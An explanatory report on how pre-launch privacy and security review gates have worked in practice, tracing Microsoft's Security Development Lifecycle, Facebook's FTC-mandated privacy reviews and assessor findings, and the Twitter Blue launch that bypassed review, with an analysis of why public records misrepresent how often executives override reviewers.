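# How launch-blocking review gates inside large technology companies have worked in practice

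## What a launch gate is, how it works and how it can fail

A launch gate is a required review that a product must pass before a company releases it to users. Large technology companies tend to run several at once. Privacy reviewers look at what personal data a product collects and who can see it. Security reviewers look for ways to break in. Trust-and-safety reviewers, whose job is to prevent abuse, fraud and harmful content, ask what a malicious user could do with the product.

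Some of these teams can formally stop a launch, while others can only advise against it. Both face colleagues who need approval to meet a deadline and often have a good deal of money at stake. A gate is tested when a reviewer says no, or should. Outsiders have trouble finding out what happens in these cases because companies seldom publish their refusals. Developers of frontier models (AI models at or near the most capable level of their time) have now written their own release rules, and older products provide a much longer record of how such rules work under pressure.

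Most gates follow a similar path. The product team files a description of what it wants to launch. Someone then rates the launch by risk, so that a new way of tracking people's location gets more scrutiny than a recoloured button. For risky launches, a reviewer sets requirements and checks near the end whether the team has met them. The reviewer then approves the launch, refuses it, or grants an exception, which is recorded permission to launch with a known requirement unmet. If the team and the reviewer cannot agree, they escalate the dispute to more senior people, who decide it. Microsoft's reviews are the easiest to follow from start to finish because the company published its rulebook.

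### How Microsoft came to have a gate

Microsoft's gate grew out of an emergency in 2001, when two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit its customers. Steve Lipner, who managed the response, called it "pretty awful and chaotic" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. A team that began with two or three people had to review all the code in Windows for security bugs, a plan he later described as "completely naive". On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates emailed every full-time employee that when new features and security conflict, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo and asked whether it was a PR smokescreen.

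The amount of staff time Microsoft committed over the next two months counts against that reading. In the last week of January, about four of Lipner's people trained the 8,500 employees who contributed to Windows, in ten sessions, as he recounted in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. From February 1, those employees stopped their other work and looked for security flaws. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the Windows division stayed shut for February and March, and that his own group was "one step ahead of the developers at every turn".

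This "security push" was a one-off effort. The gate itself, called the Final Security Review, came later. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) date it to late 2002 and early 2003 and credit it with a significant effect on the default settings of Windows Server 2003. At a 2004 meeting, the company's leaders made the whole procedure compulsory under the name Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL. Lipner remembers Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, saying there that "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore". The rule took effect on July 1, 2004, and Microsoft later reported fewer vulnerabilities in the products that had been through the SDL.

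### One product's way through the review

In 2012 Microsoft released an edition of the rulebook that it presented as the process its own product groups used, lightly edited to remove internal references. The edition included a disclaimer that actual practice could differ, so it is good evidence of the rules but much weaker evidence of how faithfully anyone followed them.

Under Microsoft's *Phase 1*, the chapter on requirements, a team first answers a short questionnaire to determine whether the SDL applies to its product. An email program, for example, meets several of the criteria because it connects to the internet, handles personal information and accepts data from strangers. A product that meets none of the criteria is exempt and gets no reviewer. In 2005 Lipner and Howard gave the "Magic School Bus" games for young children as an example of exempt software, but by 2012 the SDL covered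 any product attractive to children of 13 and under.

The team must meet the requirements in force on the day it registers. This protects it from new demands halfway through the work, with two exceptions. By release it must also meet every requirement more than a year old, and the security engineers may add new ones at any time if a new threat appears. The team also gets a security advisor, who Microsoft (2010), in its simplified guide to the SDL, required to come from outside the project team and to be free to certify a failure without the team's interference.

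The next step is a risk assessment. On the security side, it identifies which parts of the program need a threat model (a structured account of how someone might attack it), which need a design review, and which need people from outside the team to try breaking in. On the privacy side, the team ticks boxes on a form like the sample in Microsoft's *Appendix C*. A product is in the top risk class, P1, if it stores or transfers personal information or continuously monitors the user. A product that only transfers anonymous data is P2, and one with none of the listed behaviours is P3. The email program is clearly P1, so its team must hold a design review with a privacy advisor before investing heavily and get that advisor's approval before release. A P3 team has no further privacy requirements.

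The sorting depends on what the product team discloses. If the team ticks the wrong box, by mistake or deliberately, a risky product can go through the easier process, where nobody has much reason to look at it again.

The advisor and the team then agree on a "bug bar", the severity at which a known flaw blocks release. The team negotiates it at the start, and the advisor approves it and may tighten it. After that, nobody may relax it, "even as a project's release date nears".

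The Final Security Review comes near the end. According to Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the release chapter, it lasts from a few days to six weeks, and teams should schedule it four to six weeks before release. It cannot begin until the team has finished its earlier security milestones. The advisor goes back over the threat models, the results of the code-scanning tools and the security bugs the team postponed or rejected. Howard's *How Do They Do It?* lists some of the questions reviewers ask, such as whether a component listens on unauthenticated connections, and whether any code runs with system-level privileges and, if so, why. Reviewers also reopen bugs developers have marked "won't fix", in case one is really a security hole.

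If the team has fixed everything, the advisor certifies the email program and it ships. If a requirement is still unmet but the advisor and the team agree on an acceptable compromise, the program passes with exceptions, which the team must log and correct in the next release. If they can't agree on one, the advisor cannot approve the program and the team cannot release it. The team can then fix what it can or escalate.

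Under the standard, no release may pass with a known vulnerability rated Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. But the same chapter lets the advisor waive a requirement when the overall risk is tolerable, so decisions must have depended heavily on how much risk a particular advisor would accept.

### Who could overrule Microsoft's reviewers

A product team could not overturn a refusal alone, and the advisor's decision was not final. Under the 2012 rules, the two sides wrote a joint report on the risk and the business reason for shipping anyway. The report typically went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company. The chapter gives no rule for resolving a disagreement between those two executives.

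The one public count of how such disputes ended comes from Scott Charney, Microsoft's vice president for Trustworthy Computing. Microsoft's *SDL Trickle Down Theory*, written by an employee, quotes a CSO Online article in which Charney told reporters that vice presidents in charge of products had disagreed with his order not to ship on five occasions. Craig Mundie, the chief research and strategy officer, settled each dispute and upheld the order every time. The employee doubted that the SDL would have survived without Mundie's support, because product managers might simply have pushed forward. Charney was describing disputes over his own orders, and his count leaves out both the orders that nobody contested and any disputes that ended before they reached Mundie.

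### When the software never stops shipping

The Final Security Review suited products with infrequent releases. When the SDL began, software came out every two to three years, according to Microsoft's later history of the procedure, and one big check before release was a great improvement on earlier practice. By the time Microsoft announced a "continuous SDL" (Microsoft, 2024), it was shipping services daily or several times a day, too often for an advisor to spend six weeks on each release.

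Microsoft responded by automating much of the checking. Software collects evidence from the developers' tools and determines whether a team has met a requirement, and Microsoft advises saving human reviews for the most critical scenarios and assets. For the company's online services, a security manager and a privacy manager still verify that the team has completed each required task before release, according to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*. Microsoft also now releases a new build in stages, first to the team that made it, then to all employees, then to customers who have opted in to early versions, and finally to everyone. The company can therefore halt a release at several later points, though some people will already be using the product by then.

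When Microsoft (2026) extended its Security Development Lifecycle to AI systems, it acknowledged that model updates and changing agent behaviour "outpace traditional review processes" and leave less time for testing. When a product changes every day, somebody has to decide which changes count as a launch, and that person has considerable control over the gate.

According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, Google requires its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product or service before launch. As described, this rule is broader than Microsoft's procedure, where the first step is to determine whether the SDL applies, and it involves lawyers as well as engineers. A rule requiring review doesn't by itself establish who can block a launch or who can overturn that decision.

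### Blocking and advisory reviews

If reviewers in a blocking review refuse approval, the launch stops unless someone with authority reverses their decision. An advisory review produces a recommendation that the product's leaders can reject.

The terms a company uses do not always show whether a review is blocking or advisory. Microsoft's 2010 guide calls its security and privacy roles "consultative in nature", but it also lets the people in those roles reject a team's plans and withhold the approval a product needs to ship. Lipner and Howard wrote that the final review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and was meant to give top management an overall picture of how well the software would withstand attack. It is more useful to ask what happens if a reviewer says no and nobody does anything further. A blocking review stops the launch until the people who want it find an executive willing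 to sign for the risk, while under an advisory review the product launches and the reviewer has to find an executive to appeal to.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, recalls in Hardcore Software's *086. The Memo (Part 2)* that the Office group had a saying, "escalation is failure". He writes that the winners feel more accountable for winning than for the decision, the losers don't feel bound by the result, and the people deciding know less about the details. He was writing about product disputes in general, but if escalating a security dispute carries the same stigma, it matters a great deal which side has to escalate.

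Either kind of gate can fail in distinct ways. Suppose a company wants to launch a feature that uploads the contact lists on users' phones to suggest new friends.

An override happens when a reviewer says no and a more senior person launches anyway. For example, a privacy reviewer might refuse a feature because it collects the phone numbers of people who never signed up. The vice president for growth might then decide that the risk is acceptable and launch the feature on schedule.

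In a bypass, a team builds or launches a product without the full required review. For example, the friends team calls its feature an "experiment", turns it on for 5% of users in one country, and never files the form, so reviewers don't know about the feature and have had no chance to refuse it.

A gate is weakened when it still exists on paper but the company has reduced its scope, threshold, staff, time or independence. A year later, the same company decides that only features collecting a *new* type of data need a human reviewer, and it cuts the time for a review from three weeks to three days. Contact lists are no longer a new type of data by then, so the next feature that collects them passes the gate without a human reviewer and still complies with the rules.

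An override can be legitimate, since somebody has to be able to overrule a reviewer who is wrong, and Microsoft's rules provide a channel for it. But a false claim that a product is exempt from the SDL or has passed its review results in immediate failure and an immediate report to the executives on both sides. The ban on relaxing the bug bar guards against one way of weakening the gate.

Microsoft argues in its current guidance, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, that no organisation can comply fully with its security standards all the time, if only because raising a standard puts teams in breach of it until they catch up. It advises that each exception have a reason, a plan to fix the problem and an expiry date, and that the severity of the risk determine which level of management approves it. Under the 2012 rules, the security advisor decided on exceptions. Moving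 that decision to managers makes someone with real authority responsible for the risk, but that manager may also want the launch. If managers renew an exception every time it expires, it becomes hard to distinguish from a lower standard.

### What gives a reviewer power

The same rule can produce quite different results at two companies, because a reviewer's power depends heavily on things outside the rule, such as the reporting line. A reviewer whose pay and promotion depend on the head of the product will find it harder to refuse that product than one who answers to somebody else. This is why Microsoft wanted its advisors to come from outside the project team, preferably from a central group. It is also why Charney's position mattered. He was a vice president disagreeing with other vice presidents, and the person who settled the dispute was not one of them.

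Control of the release system matters as much. A team that can release software itself can skip the review by not telling the reviewer, whereas a team whose release system requires the reviewer's approval has to get around that control. Microsoft's 2010 guide recommends a tracking application in which developers can upload their evidence but cannot use the functions reserved for advisors. The 2012 rules nevertheless list release "without the appropriate signoff" as a violation, so Microsoft evidently thought a team could still release software without approval.

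A reviewer also has to know what the product is. Google's Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, is the best-known case of someone taking that knowledge away. Yonatan Zunger had the job of writing its privacy review in 2017. According to The Intercept, which spoke to him and three other people who worked on the project, executives shut privacy and security staff out of key meetings. When the company's leaders finally met to discuss the project, nobody told Zunger or the security team, and they missed it. Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions. On this account the executives had no need to overrule Zunger, since he never got to put his objections to the people who would decide. (Zunger later moved to Microsoft, and Technology Record's *Microsoft’s expanded SDL aims to advance ‘trustworthy AI’ as threats evolve* names him as the author of the 2026 post on extending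 the SDL to AI.)

The later a review starts, the more disruptive a refusal is, because by then the company may have announced a launch date and booked advertising. In 2005 Lipner and Howard placed the final review two to six months before the software was complete. By 2012 the recommended lead was four to six weeks before release. Faster release cycles and more checking earlier in development may explain the change. Staffing can also make a gate harder to enforce. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles, and Microsoft deliberately kept its central security team small so that most of the work stayed with the product teams.

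The remaining support is legal backing, which the SDL started without. Ballmer made the procedure compulsory, and a later chief executive could in principle have made it optional. At some companies, a consent order backs the review. This is a settlement with a regulator, in the United States usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that binds the company for years. A reviewer there can point out that a launch would break the order, and that argument works even when no executive is sympathetic.

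### Why the public record misleads

The known cases of reviewers saying no may make launch gates look weaker than they are, because a veto is more likely to become public if it is overridden. Once the product launches, it can hurt users, and their lawyers and regulators can demand documents. The overruled reviewer also has a grievance and perhaps a copy of the memo. When a veto holds, the product never reaches anyone it could hurt, and the company gains little by announcing that it nearly shipped something dangerous.

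Overrides can look far more common than they are if the public is more likely to learn of them than of vetoes that held. In a hypothetical company, reviewers issue 50 vetoes over some years, and executives override 5 of them. If the public learns of 40% of the overridden vetoes and 2% of the ones that held, it hears of about three vetoes. Two of those three were overridden, compared with one in ten of all the vetoes issued.

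| | Vetoes | Share the public learns of | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Held | 45 | 2% | 0.9 |
| Total | 50 | | 2.9 |

The public sees about two overrides and one veto that held. It would reasonably conclude that executives at this company override reviewers about two times in three, when the true rate is one in ten. Luck also matters with so few cases. If each case leaks or stays secret independently, there is a 40% chance (0.98 to the power of 45) that no veto that held ever becomes public, and the company would then appear never to have accepted one.

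In general, let *p* be the true share of vetoes that executives override, *a* the chance that an overridden veto becomes public, and *b* the chance that a veto that held becomes public. The share of overrides among the public cases is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For a given *p*, only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the answer. In the invented case the ratio is 20, and a true rate of 10% shows up as 69%. An outsider who knew the ratio could work back from the 69% to the true rate. The same 69% would imply a true rate of about 31% if the ratio were 5, and 69% if it were 1. Nobody outside a company knows its ratio, and probably few people inside do. A well-documented override is good evidence that an override can happen at that company, and of how it happens, but without the ratio even many such cases don't show how often overrides happen.

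Even a complete list of vetoes would leave out some of a gate's failures and successes. A launch that bypasses review produces no veto, and a reviewer who expects to be overruled may not object. If the invented company's reviewers had withheld ten more objections for that reason, they would in effect have lost 15 times out of 60, or 25%, while the official override rate stayed at 10%. Microsoft assigned an advisor at the start of a project partly to avoid late security surprises, so a team that changed its design after an early conversation would never have faced a refusal. A low number of vetoes at the final review could therefore mean that the gate works well or that everybody ignores it.

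Selective reporting can also make a gate look more effective than it is. Charney's five orders became public because he mentioned them to reporters, and an executive has more reason to mention orders that held than any that didn't.

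## What regulators and sworn witnesses found at Facebook and Twitter

Executives can usually choose which refusals to tell reporters about, as Charney did at Microsoft, but they have much less choice when a regulator demands their documents or a government lawyer questions their former staff under oath. Both have happened at Facebook (now Meta) and Twitter (now X), because each signed a consent order with the FTC that made review before launch a legal duty.

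### What the Facebook order requires before a launch

Facebook has been under an FTC order since 2012, when the agency accused it of sharing information it had told users they could restrict. The order required a comprehensive privacy programme and outside assessments of it. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an outside developer's app. The Justice Department sued in 2019, alleging that Facebook had misled users about who could see their data and had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks. Facebook had been required to hire outside assessors for seven years by then, so that requirement alone was not enough.

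Facebook settled the case by paying $5 billion and accepting a far more detailed order, without admitting or denying the allegations. Part VII of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to review "each new or modified product, service, or practice" involving personal information before implementing it. Facebook must assess the privacy risks, the safeguards against them, and whether users are getting adequate notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. It must also document the result. The order's examples are approval, approval on condition that the team adds safeguards, and rejection.

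Facebook's privacy review covers more than Microsoft's SDL, which exempted products that met none of its criteria. Small changes get a lighter procedure but are not exempt. If a change presents a "material risk", the company must also write a Privacy Review Statement. Such changes include completely new products, products aimed at minors, and products that involve health, financial or biometric information.

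The hypothetical feature that uploads users' contact lists would almost certainly need a statement. Its team would have to describe what data it collects, how it will use, keep and share the data, and how users agree to this. The team would also have to list every known safeguard it had decided against, such as collecting fewer details about each contact, and say why. This last requirement is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because a team that rejects a safer design for the sake of growth has to write that down in a document that the outside assessor will later receive.

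The order does not explicitly bar Facebook from launching a product that its review rejected. The company must have safeguards that control the material risks it has identified, so launching a rejected product could well breach the order. But Facebook can decide whether its review is blocking or advisory and who may override it, and the order's reference to a review's "decision or recommendation" suggests that either is acceptable. The order also doesn't require a person to conduct the review, which began to matter when Meta automated much of the work.

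The order closely regulates who answers for the programme. Facebook must designate compliance officers, including a chief privacy officer for product, and can remove them only if a majority of a board committee of independent directors agrees. An executive who loses an argument with the chief privacy officer therefore can't simply have that officer replaced. The order doesn't give the same protection to lower-level reviewers, who handle most launches.

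Every quarter the compliance officers send Mark Zuckerberg and the assessor a report that summarises the reviews of risky products and lists all the privacy decisions. Zuckerberg and the officers then certify to the FTC that the programme complies with the order in all material respects, and that they know of no material breach the company hasn't corrected or disclosed. In certifying, Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, assurances from the staff who run the programme, and summaries and incident reports, so he can sign in good faith even if his staff leave a problematic launch out of the summary.

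Facebook selects the outside assessor, subject to the approval of the board committee and the FTC. The assessor examines the whole programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for twenty years, but does not approve individual products. It must identify any gaps or weaknesses and may not base its findings primarily on what management tells it. It also meets the board committee every quarter without management present. If the FTC asks for its documents, it cannot withhold them by claiming trade secrets or legal privilege.

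### What the first assessor found

Facebook chose Protiviti, a consulting firm, and government officials approved it. Protiviti's first report, submitted on July 1, 2021, covered October 25, 2020 to April 22, 2021. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023, quotes parts of it. Protiviti found that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place but that their maturity and completeness varied. It concluded that the "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial additional work and more investment. FTC staff went further and concluded that the worst deficiencies, together with the total number of deficiencies, presented substantial risks to the public.

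An outsider can't easily judge whether they were right, because the number of gaps and almost all the detail are blacked out in the public version. In the section on privacy review, which matters most here, only the heading and footnotes are visible. The footnotes on Protiviti's criticisms refer to more than a thousand numbered paragraphs in a separate document. A "gap" in privacy review might mean that teams were launching products without telling the reviewers, that reviewers were approving statements they hadn't read, or that somebody was filing the paperwork late. The first would be a bypass and the last an administrative nuisance, but a reader can't tell from the public text which Protiviti meant.

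The FTC published its allegations about two products. Facebook had announced in April 2018 that an app would stop receiving a user's data if the user hadn't opened it for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving the data until June 2020. The other product was Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Facebook told parents that children could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved, but coding errors let some children into group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts.

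One of the Messenger Kids errors is the kind a launch review can easily miss. Messenger, the ordinary app for adults and teenagers, let people add others to a video call already in progress, but the safeguards that kept unapproved contacts away from children did not work with that feature. A reviewer who looked at only the call feature or only the parental approval rule would have seen nothing wrong, because both plans were sound. The risk came from combining them, and the fault was in the code.

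Facebook fixed the last of the Messenger Kids errors in July 2019, before the 2020 order, and the old apps received data for only about two months after the order took effect. Both cases are therefore weak tests of the review the order created. The FTC's evidence on that review is Protiviti's report.

### The proposal to halt every launch

The FTC responded by proposing to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses.

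The FTC's rule was less targeted than an ordinary veto. A reviewer who blocks the contact-list feature does so because of a problem with that feature, whereas under the FTC's rule a weakness in employee training could have held up a harmless change to WhatsApp. *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors data* (2023), a critical commentary by lawyers, called the provision extraordinary and complained that it would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" across Meta's services.

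Meta selects the assessor, and withholding confirmation would have frozen most of Meta's business, so the assessor would have had a strong incentive to decide that a given weakness wasn't "material". The FTC's power to approve the assessor creates an opposing incentive, though probably a weaker one. If Microsoft is right that no organisation meets all its own standards all the time, the rule's effect would have depended on how serious a gap had to be before it counted.

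The less conspicuous changes in the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* might have done more to keep the gate working. Meta would have had to list all product changes except simple code fixes, and record whether each one had gone through privacy review and why or why not. This requirement targets changes that bypass review. Under the 2020 order, the company keeps records of the reviews it has done, so a change that nobody submitted doesn't appear in them. With a list of all changes, an assessor could identify the unreviewed ones and ask about them.

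The proposal also tightened the middle option, approval on condition that the team adds safeguards. A team can promise a safeguard and then neglect it after launch. The proposed order would have required any new safeguard to be fully working by the day the product reached consumers. Meta would then have had to test whether its safeguards worked within 60 days of launch and add any others that were needed within 90 days of launch. Reviewers would also have had to consider each feature both alone and as part of the broader product, which is the kind of check the Messenger Kids video calls needed.

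### Meta's reply, and how good it is

In its first response, a statement printed by Insurance Journal (2023), Meta accused Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, of using any measure she could "to antagonize American business". The company described its privacy programme as industry-leading and the product of "vast resources".

Meta's formal answer of April 2024 ran to 179 pages. Most of it concerned the limits of the FTC's legal powers, but Meta (2024) also argued that it had complied with the programme requirements and had disclosed the coding errors itself. It accused the FTC of acting just before the first full assessment, and of confusing gaps in a programme with an ineffective programme.

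The complaint about timing has merit. Protiviti's 2021 report was the first of a series and covered only the programme's first 180 days. Its evidence was two years old when the FTC issued its proposal on May 3, 2023. Under the order, the next assessment covered the two years to April 2023 and was due within 60 days, around late June. The FTC could have waited seven weeks for a far more thorough and up-to-date report.

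Meta also has a point about gaps. The order requires the assessor to look for them, and a first assessment that found none at a company that size would be hard to believe. Treating every honest list of weaknesses as grounds for new penalties would encourage assessors to report fewer weaknesses.

Meta had agreed to have the programme in place within 180 days, and Protiviti, the assessor Meta had picked, found substantial work still to do after a further 180. Protiviti's report is decent evidence that the programme was incomplete in the spring of 2021, but weak evidence about its state in 2023. The published version contains nothing on whether anyone at Meta overruled a reviewer. The FTC never claimed to have proved its case. Its order to show cause sets out what the agency had "reason to believe", and in its published questions and answers the FTC called the underlying findings preliminary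 and noted that Meta would have a chance to respond.

Nobody has tested those findings since, because the FTC and Meta have been arguing over who can change the settlement. The dispute stems from how they drafted it. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains that the detailed restrictions on Facebook are in an FTC order rather than the court's 2020 order. Facebook agreed that the FTC could reopen its own earlier case and enter the new order there. The government argues that the FTC can therefore revise that order like any of its others, while Meta argues that changing a court-approved settlement is up to the court.

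The FTC's commissioners heard Meta's legal objections in November 2024. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya asked why Facebook's 2011 consent to modification shouldn't still apply. Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, answered that the 2020 order had replaced the earlier one and that nobody had carried that consent over (FTC transcript, *Facebook OTSC Hearing Oral Argument*, 2024). In May 2025 an appeals court ruled that a federal district court could consider Meta's challenge (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the government opposed Meta's renewed request for the court to stop the FTC (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* describes a hearing at which Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction.

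The bar on new launches had still not taken effect in late 2026, three and a half years after the FTC proposed it. Meta kept releasing products under the 2020 order throughout. When a company is willing to litigate, a regulator evidently needs much longer than a product cycle to block launches.

### Twitter before the takeover

Twitter's first consent order, issued in 2011 after hackers got into its internal systems, required a security programme and an outside assessment every two years. One of the resulting documents, Ernst & Young's *Report of Independent Accountants*, covers the two years to September 12, 2021. It examines a "Management Assertion", in which Twitter's managers claimed that they had established and implemented a comprehensive security programme. Examinations of this kind involve real testing, but management writes the claim being tested. The 2020 Facebook order's rule against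 relying primarily on management's assertions looks like an attempt to avoid this.

Peiter Zatko ran security at Twitter during part of the same period, until the company dismissed him in January 2022. In a whistleblower disclosure to federal agencies that summer, he alleged, among other things, that few of Twitter's projects followed its secure development process, which was meant to serve the same purpose as Microsoft's SDL. Twitter rejected his account as false and misleading, and a dismissed executive has reasons to be harsh. If he was right, though, most projects never reached a security gate, and records of what reviewers approved or refused would not show this.

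Separately, the government found that between 2013 and 2019 Twitter had used email addresses and phone numbers for advertising after collecting them to secure people's accounts. Twitter settled in May 2022 with a $150 million penalty and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order* (2022). According to Hunton's *Twitter to pay 150 million to settle allegations of data misuse*, a law firm's summary, Twitter's main duties were to conduct a privacy review and write a report before implementing any new product or service that collects users' nonpublic personal information, and to obtain regular assessments from an independent assessor approved by the FTC.

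The new order, like Facebook's, relied on named people. According to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), it restricts decisions about collecting, using or disclosing user information to a small group of designated officers. It also lets FTC staff question witnesses without asking a court first, and send the company questions that it must answer within fourteen days under penalty of perjury. Elon Musk had signed the agreement to buy the company a month before the order took effect.

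### The launch of Twitter Blue

Musk completed the purchase on October 27, 2022, and Twitter had no general counsel from that day on. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on November 9 and the chief privacy officer on November 10, according to a letter from the company's lawyers that X Corp. cites in its petition.

On November 9, thirteen days after the takeover, Twitter launched a new version of its subscription service, Twitter Blue. For about $8 a month, anyone could now buy the check mark that had previously meant Twitter had confirmed who an account belonged to. The people responsible for reviewing the launch were leaving the company.

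The main sworn evidence on the Twitter Blue launch is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). The FTC had questioned Damien Kieran, the former chief privacy officer, Lea Kissner, the former chief information security officer, and Andrew Sayler, the former director of security engineering. Government lawyers used their depositions to argue that the court should keep the FTC order in force. The lawyers wrote that Musk "insisted" on launching Blue "on an accelerated basis, despite staffing limitations", a passage quoted in Newsday's *US says Elon Musk should not be immune to testifying*. According to the former employees, the service launched without the security and privacy review that Twitter's process required.

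Staff had also warned that people would buy the check mark to impersonate others. Within days of the launch, buyers were posing as companies and public figures, and Twitter suspended sign-ups.

The schedule left too little time for the review, so Blue bypassed it without Musk having to override a formal refusal. Google executives had kept the privacy reviewer out of the meetings on Project Dragonfly. Blue is more instructive in one respect, because the deadline was enough to bypass the review even though everybody at Twitter knew about the product and the legal duty to review it.

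It's less clear that a proper review would have prevented the harm. The order concerns personal information, so a privacy reviewer would have examined what Blue collected from subscribers and how Twitter stored it. Impersonation is a trust and safety matter, and the duty to review new products, as Hunton summarises it, doesn't cover it, so the warnings about impersonation were in effect advisory. Twitter could have completed every privacy document the order required and still launched a check mark that anyone could buy under a false name.

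The departures did more lasting damage to the review gate than one rushed launch. Kissner testified that mass layoffs and other cost-cutting by Musk and others had "impaired" the company's technical capabilities, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2023). Some members of the security and privacy teams left because they feared having to violate the order. David Roque of Ernst & Young, then the company's independent assessor, testified that "the entire internal audit team" had gone, along with the compliance functions.

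By this report's definition, that is a severe weakening. The order's duties still applied in full, but many of the people who knew how to carry them out had left. The rules that protect Facebook's compliance officers from dismissal would not have helped much, since Twitter's senior officers resigned. A consent order that requires a company to have a responsible officer can't make that person stay, and a replacement who arrives in the middle of a launch knows less and has less standing to object.

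### The security staff who limited outside access

A few weeks after Blue, Twitter's remaining security staff had more success. Musk had invited several journalists to examine internal messages for what became known as the Twitter Files. Sayler testified that Musk wanted access for outsiders who "had not undergone our regular vetting process". According to Newsday, Sayler felt the way Musk asked suggested "some degree of disregard" for how sensitive that level of access was.

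Khan later told Congress that longtime security employees stepped in and set limits because they worried that the arrangement could expose users' private information and breach the order. She said employees looked up material for the journalists instead of giving them direct access to Twitter's systems.

This was a request for access, not a product launch, but it is one of the few documented cases in which technical staff restrained the most powerful person in a company. They had no sympathetic executive to appeal to, but a legal order seems to have been enough to secure a compromise. The journalists could do their work through an employee, without direct access to users' data. The outcome became public only because the FTC was investigating. Khan was defending that investigation against critics in Congress, so she had an interest in showing that the order had done some good.

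X Corp. argues that one of the FTC's demands had no meaningful connection with privacy and suggests that its purpose was to intimidate the company's new owner. On December 13, 2022, FTC staff demanded that the company identify every journalist to whom it had given access to internal communications, and named four of them. The testimony about unvetted outsiders does connect the demand to privacy, since an order on user data covers who can look at that data. But the FTC could have asked what the journalists could see without asking for all their names and the purpose of their access.

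### The pressure on Twitter's auditor

The government's other problem was its treatment of the assessor. Roque testified that FTC staff seemed to be trying to sway his firm's conclusions before the work had begun. According to the passages X Corp. quotes, the agency conveyed that it expected Ernst & Young to find deficiencies. It gave the firm a list of the types of procedures it expected. Roque also said he had been told that if the report lacked certain findings, the firm "should expect the FTC would follow up very significantly". Ernst & Young resigned as assessor in early 2023.

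The FTC's conduct may have an innocent explanation. It had good reason to expect deficiencies at a company that had just lost its internal auditors, its compliance staff and most of the executives who ran the programme, and a regulator that approves an assessor may reasonably say which tests it wants. Telling an assessor that a clean report will bring trouble is harder to defend, because it makes a critical report less credible. If Ernst & Young had then condemned Twitter's programme, nobody could have been sure whether the firm had found the faults or was writing what it thought the FTC wanted.

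Roque's testimony shows that regulators can pressure assessors, though the more common worry is that the company chooses and pays them. An assessor caught between the two may decide, as Ernst & Young did, that the client isn't worth keeping.

Both sides quoted selectively from the same set of depositions. Government lawyers quoted Kissner and Sayler on layoffs and haste, and X quoted Roque on the FTC. The witnesses faced penalties for lying, which makes their specific factual statements more reliable than most of what insiders tell reporters. But the lawyers who asked the questions were building a case, and other lawyers then chose which answers to print. Several witnesses had also left the company in circumstances that gave them no reason to flatter it.

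### How the Twitter case turned out

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) describes X's July 2023 request to end or change the consent order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk. The court refused that November, and the consent order stayed in force.

X then began to pass its assessments. FTI Consulting, which the FTC approved to replace Ernst & Young, completed two of them. According to X Corp., FTI found that X had "implemented and maintained" the required programme in the two years to May 2025, with no material noncompliance. X quotes the favourable sentences in its own petition, and much of the surrounding text is redacted. That period also began more than six months after the Blue launch. Still, the most recent outside assessment of X's programme is favourable. A company can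 apparently lose most of its compliance leadership and later rebuild its programme enough to satisfy an outside assessor.

On May 15, 2026, X petitioned the FTC to set the order aside. It argued that the company that broke the rules no longer exists, that everyone responsible has left, and that compliance has cost it close to $17 million. Government lawyers had cited those departures in 2023 as a danger to users. X also argued that the order duplicates other laws, and that European data protection law already requires an impact assessment before a new service is introduced.

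The argument about duplication deserves more attention than the one about cost. If X must already assess new services for European regulators, the extra paperwork for the FTC may add little. But the American order also adds an outside assessor, designated officers and the FTC's power to demand sworn answers, and these produced nearly everything the public knows about the Blue launch.

The petition has drawn predictably divided responses. In *EFF and Allies*, Budington (2026) made the digital-rights case that changing its name shouldn't free X from its obligations. An Iowa-led coalition of 12 states backed the company (MediaPost, *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*, 2026). Later in July, three senators urged the FTC to reject the petition, arguing that X had not "even come close" to showing that the order was obsolete (MediaPost, *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To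 Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order*, 2026).

### The records that could settle the question

None of this evidence includes a count of the launches that reviewers refused. The FTC investigates when it suspects that a company has broken a promise to users, so its files are full of things that went wrong. Settlements limit the evidence further, because a company that settles without admitting or denying the allegations never has to call its reviewers to testify in defense of the system.

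Yet the 2020 order may have produced the missing figures. Each quarter, Facebook's compliance officers must give the assessor, and the FTC on request, a list of all privacy decisions made under the review requirement. More than twenty of these lists should exist by 2026. Comparing the rejections on them with the products Meta later released could show how often a rejected product launched anyway, and how often it was made safer first.

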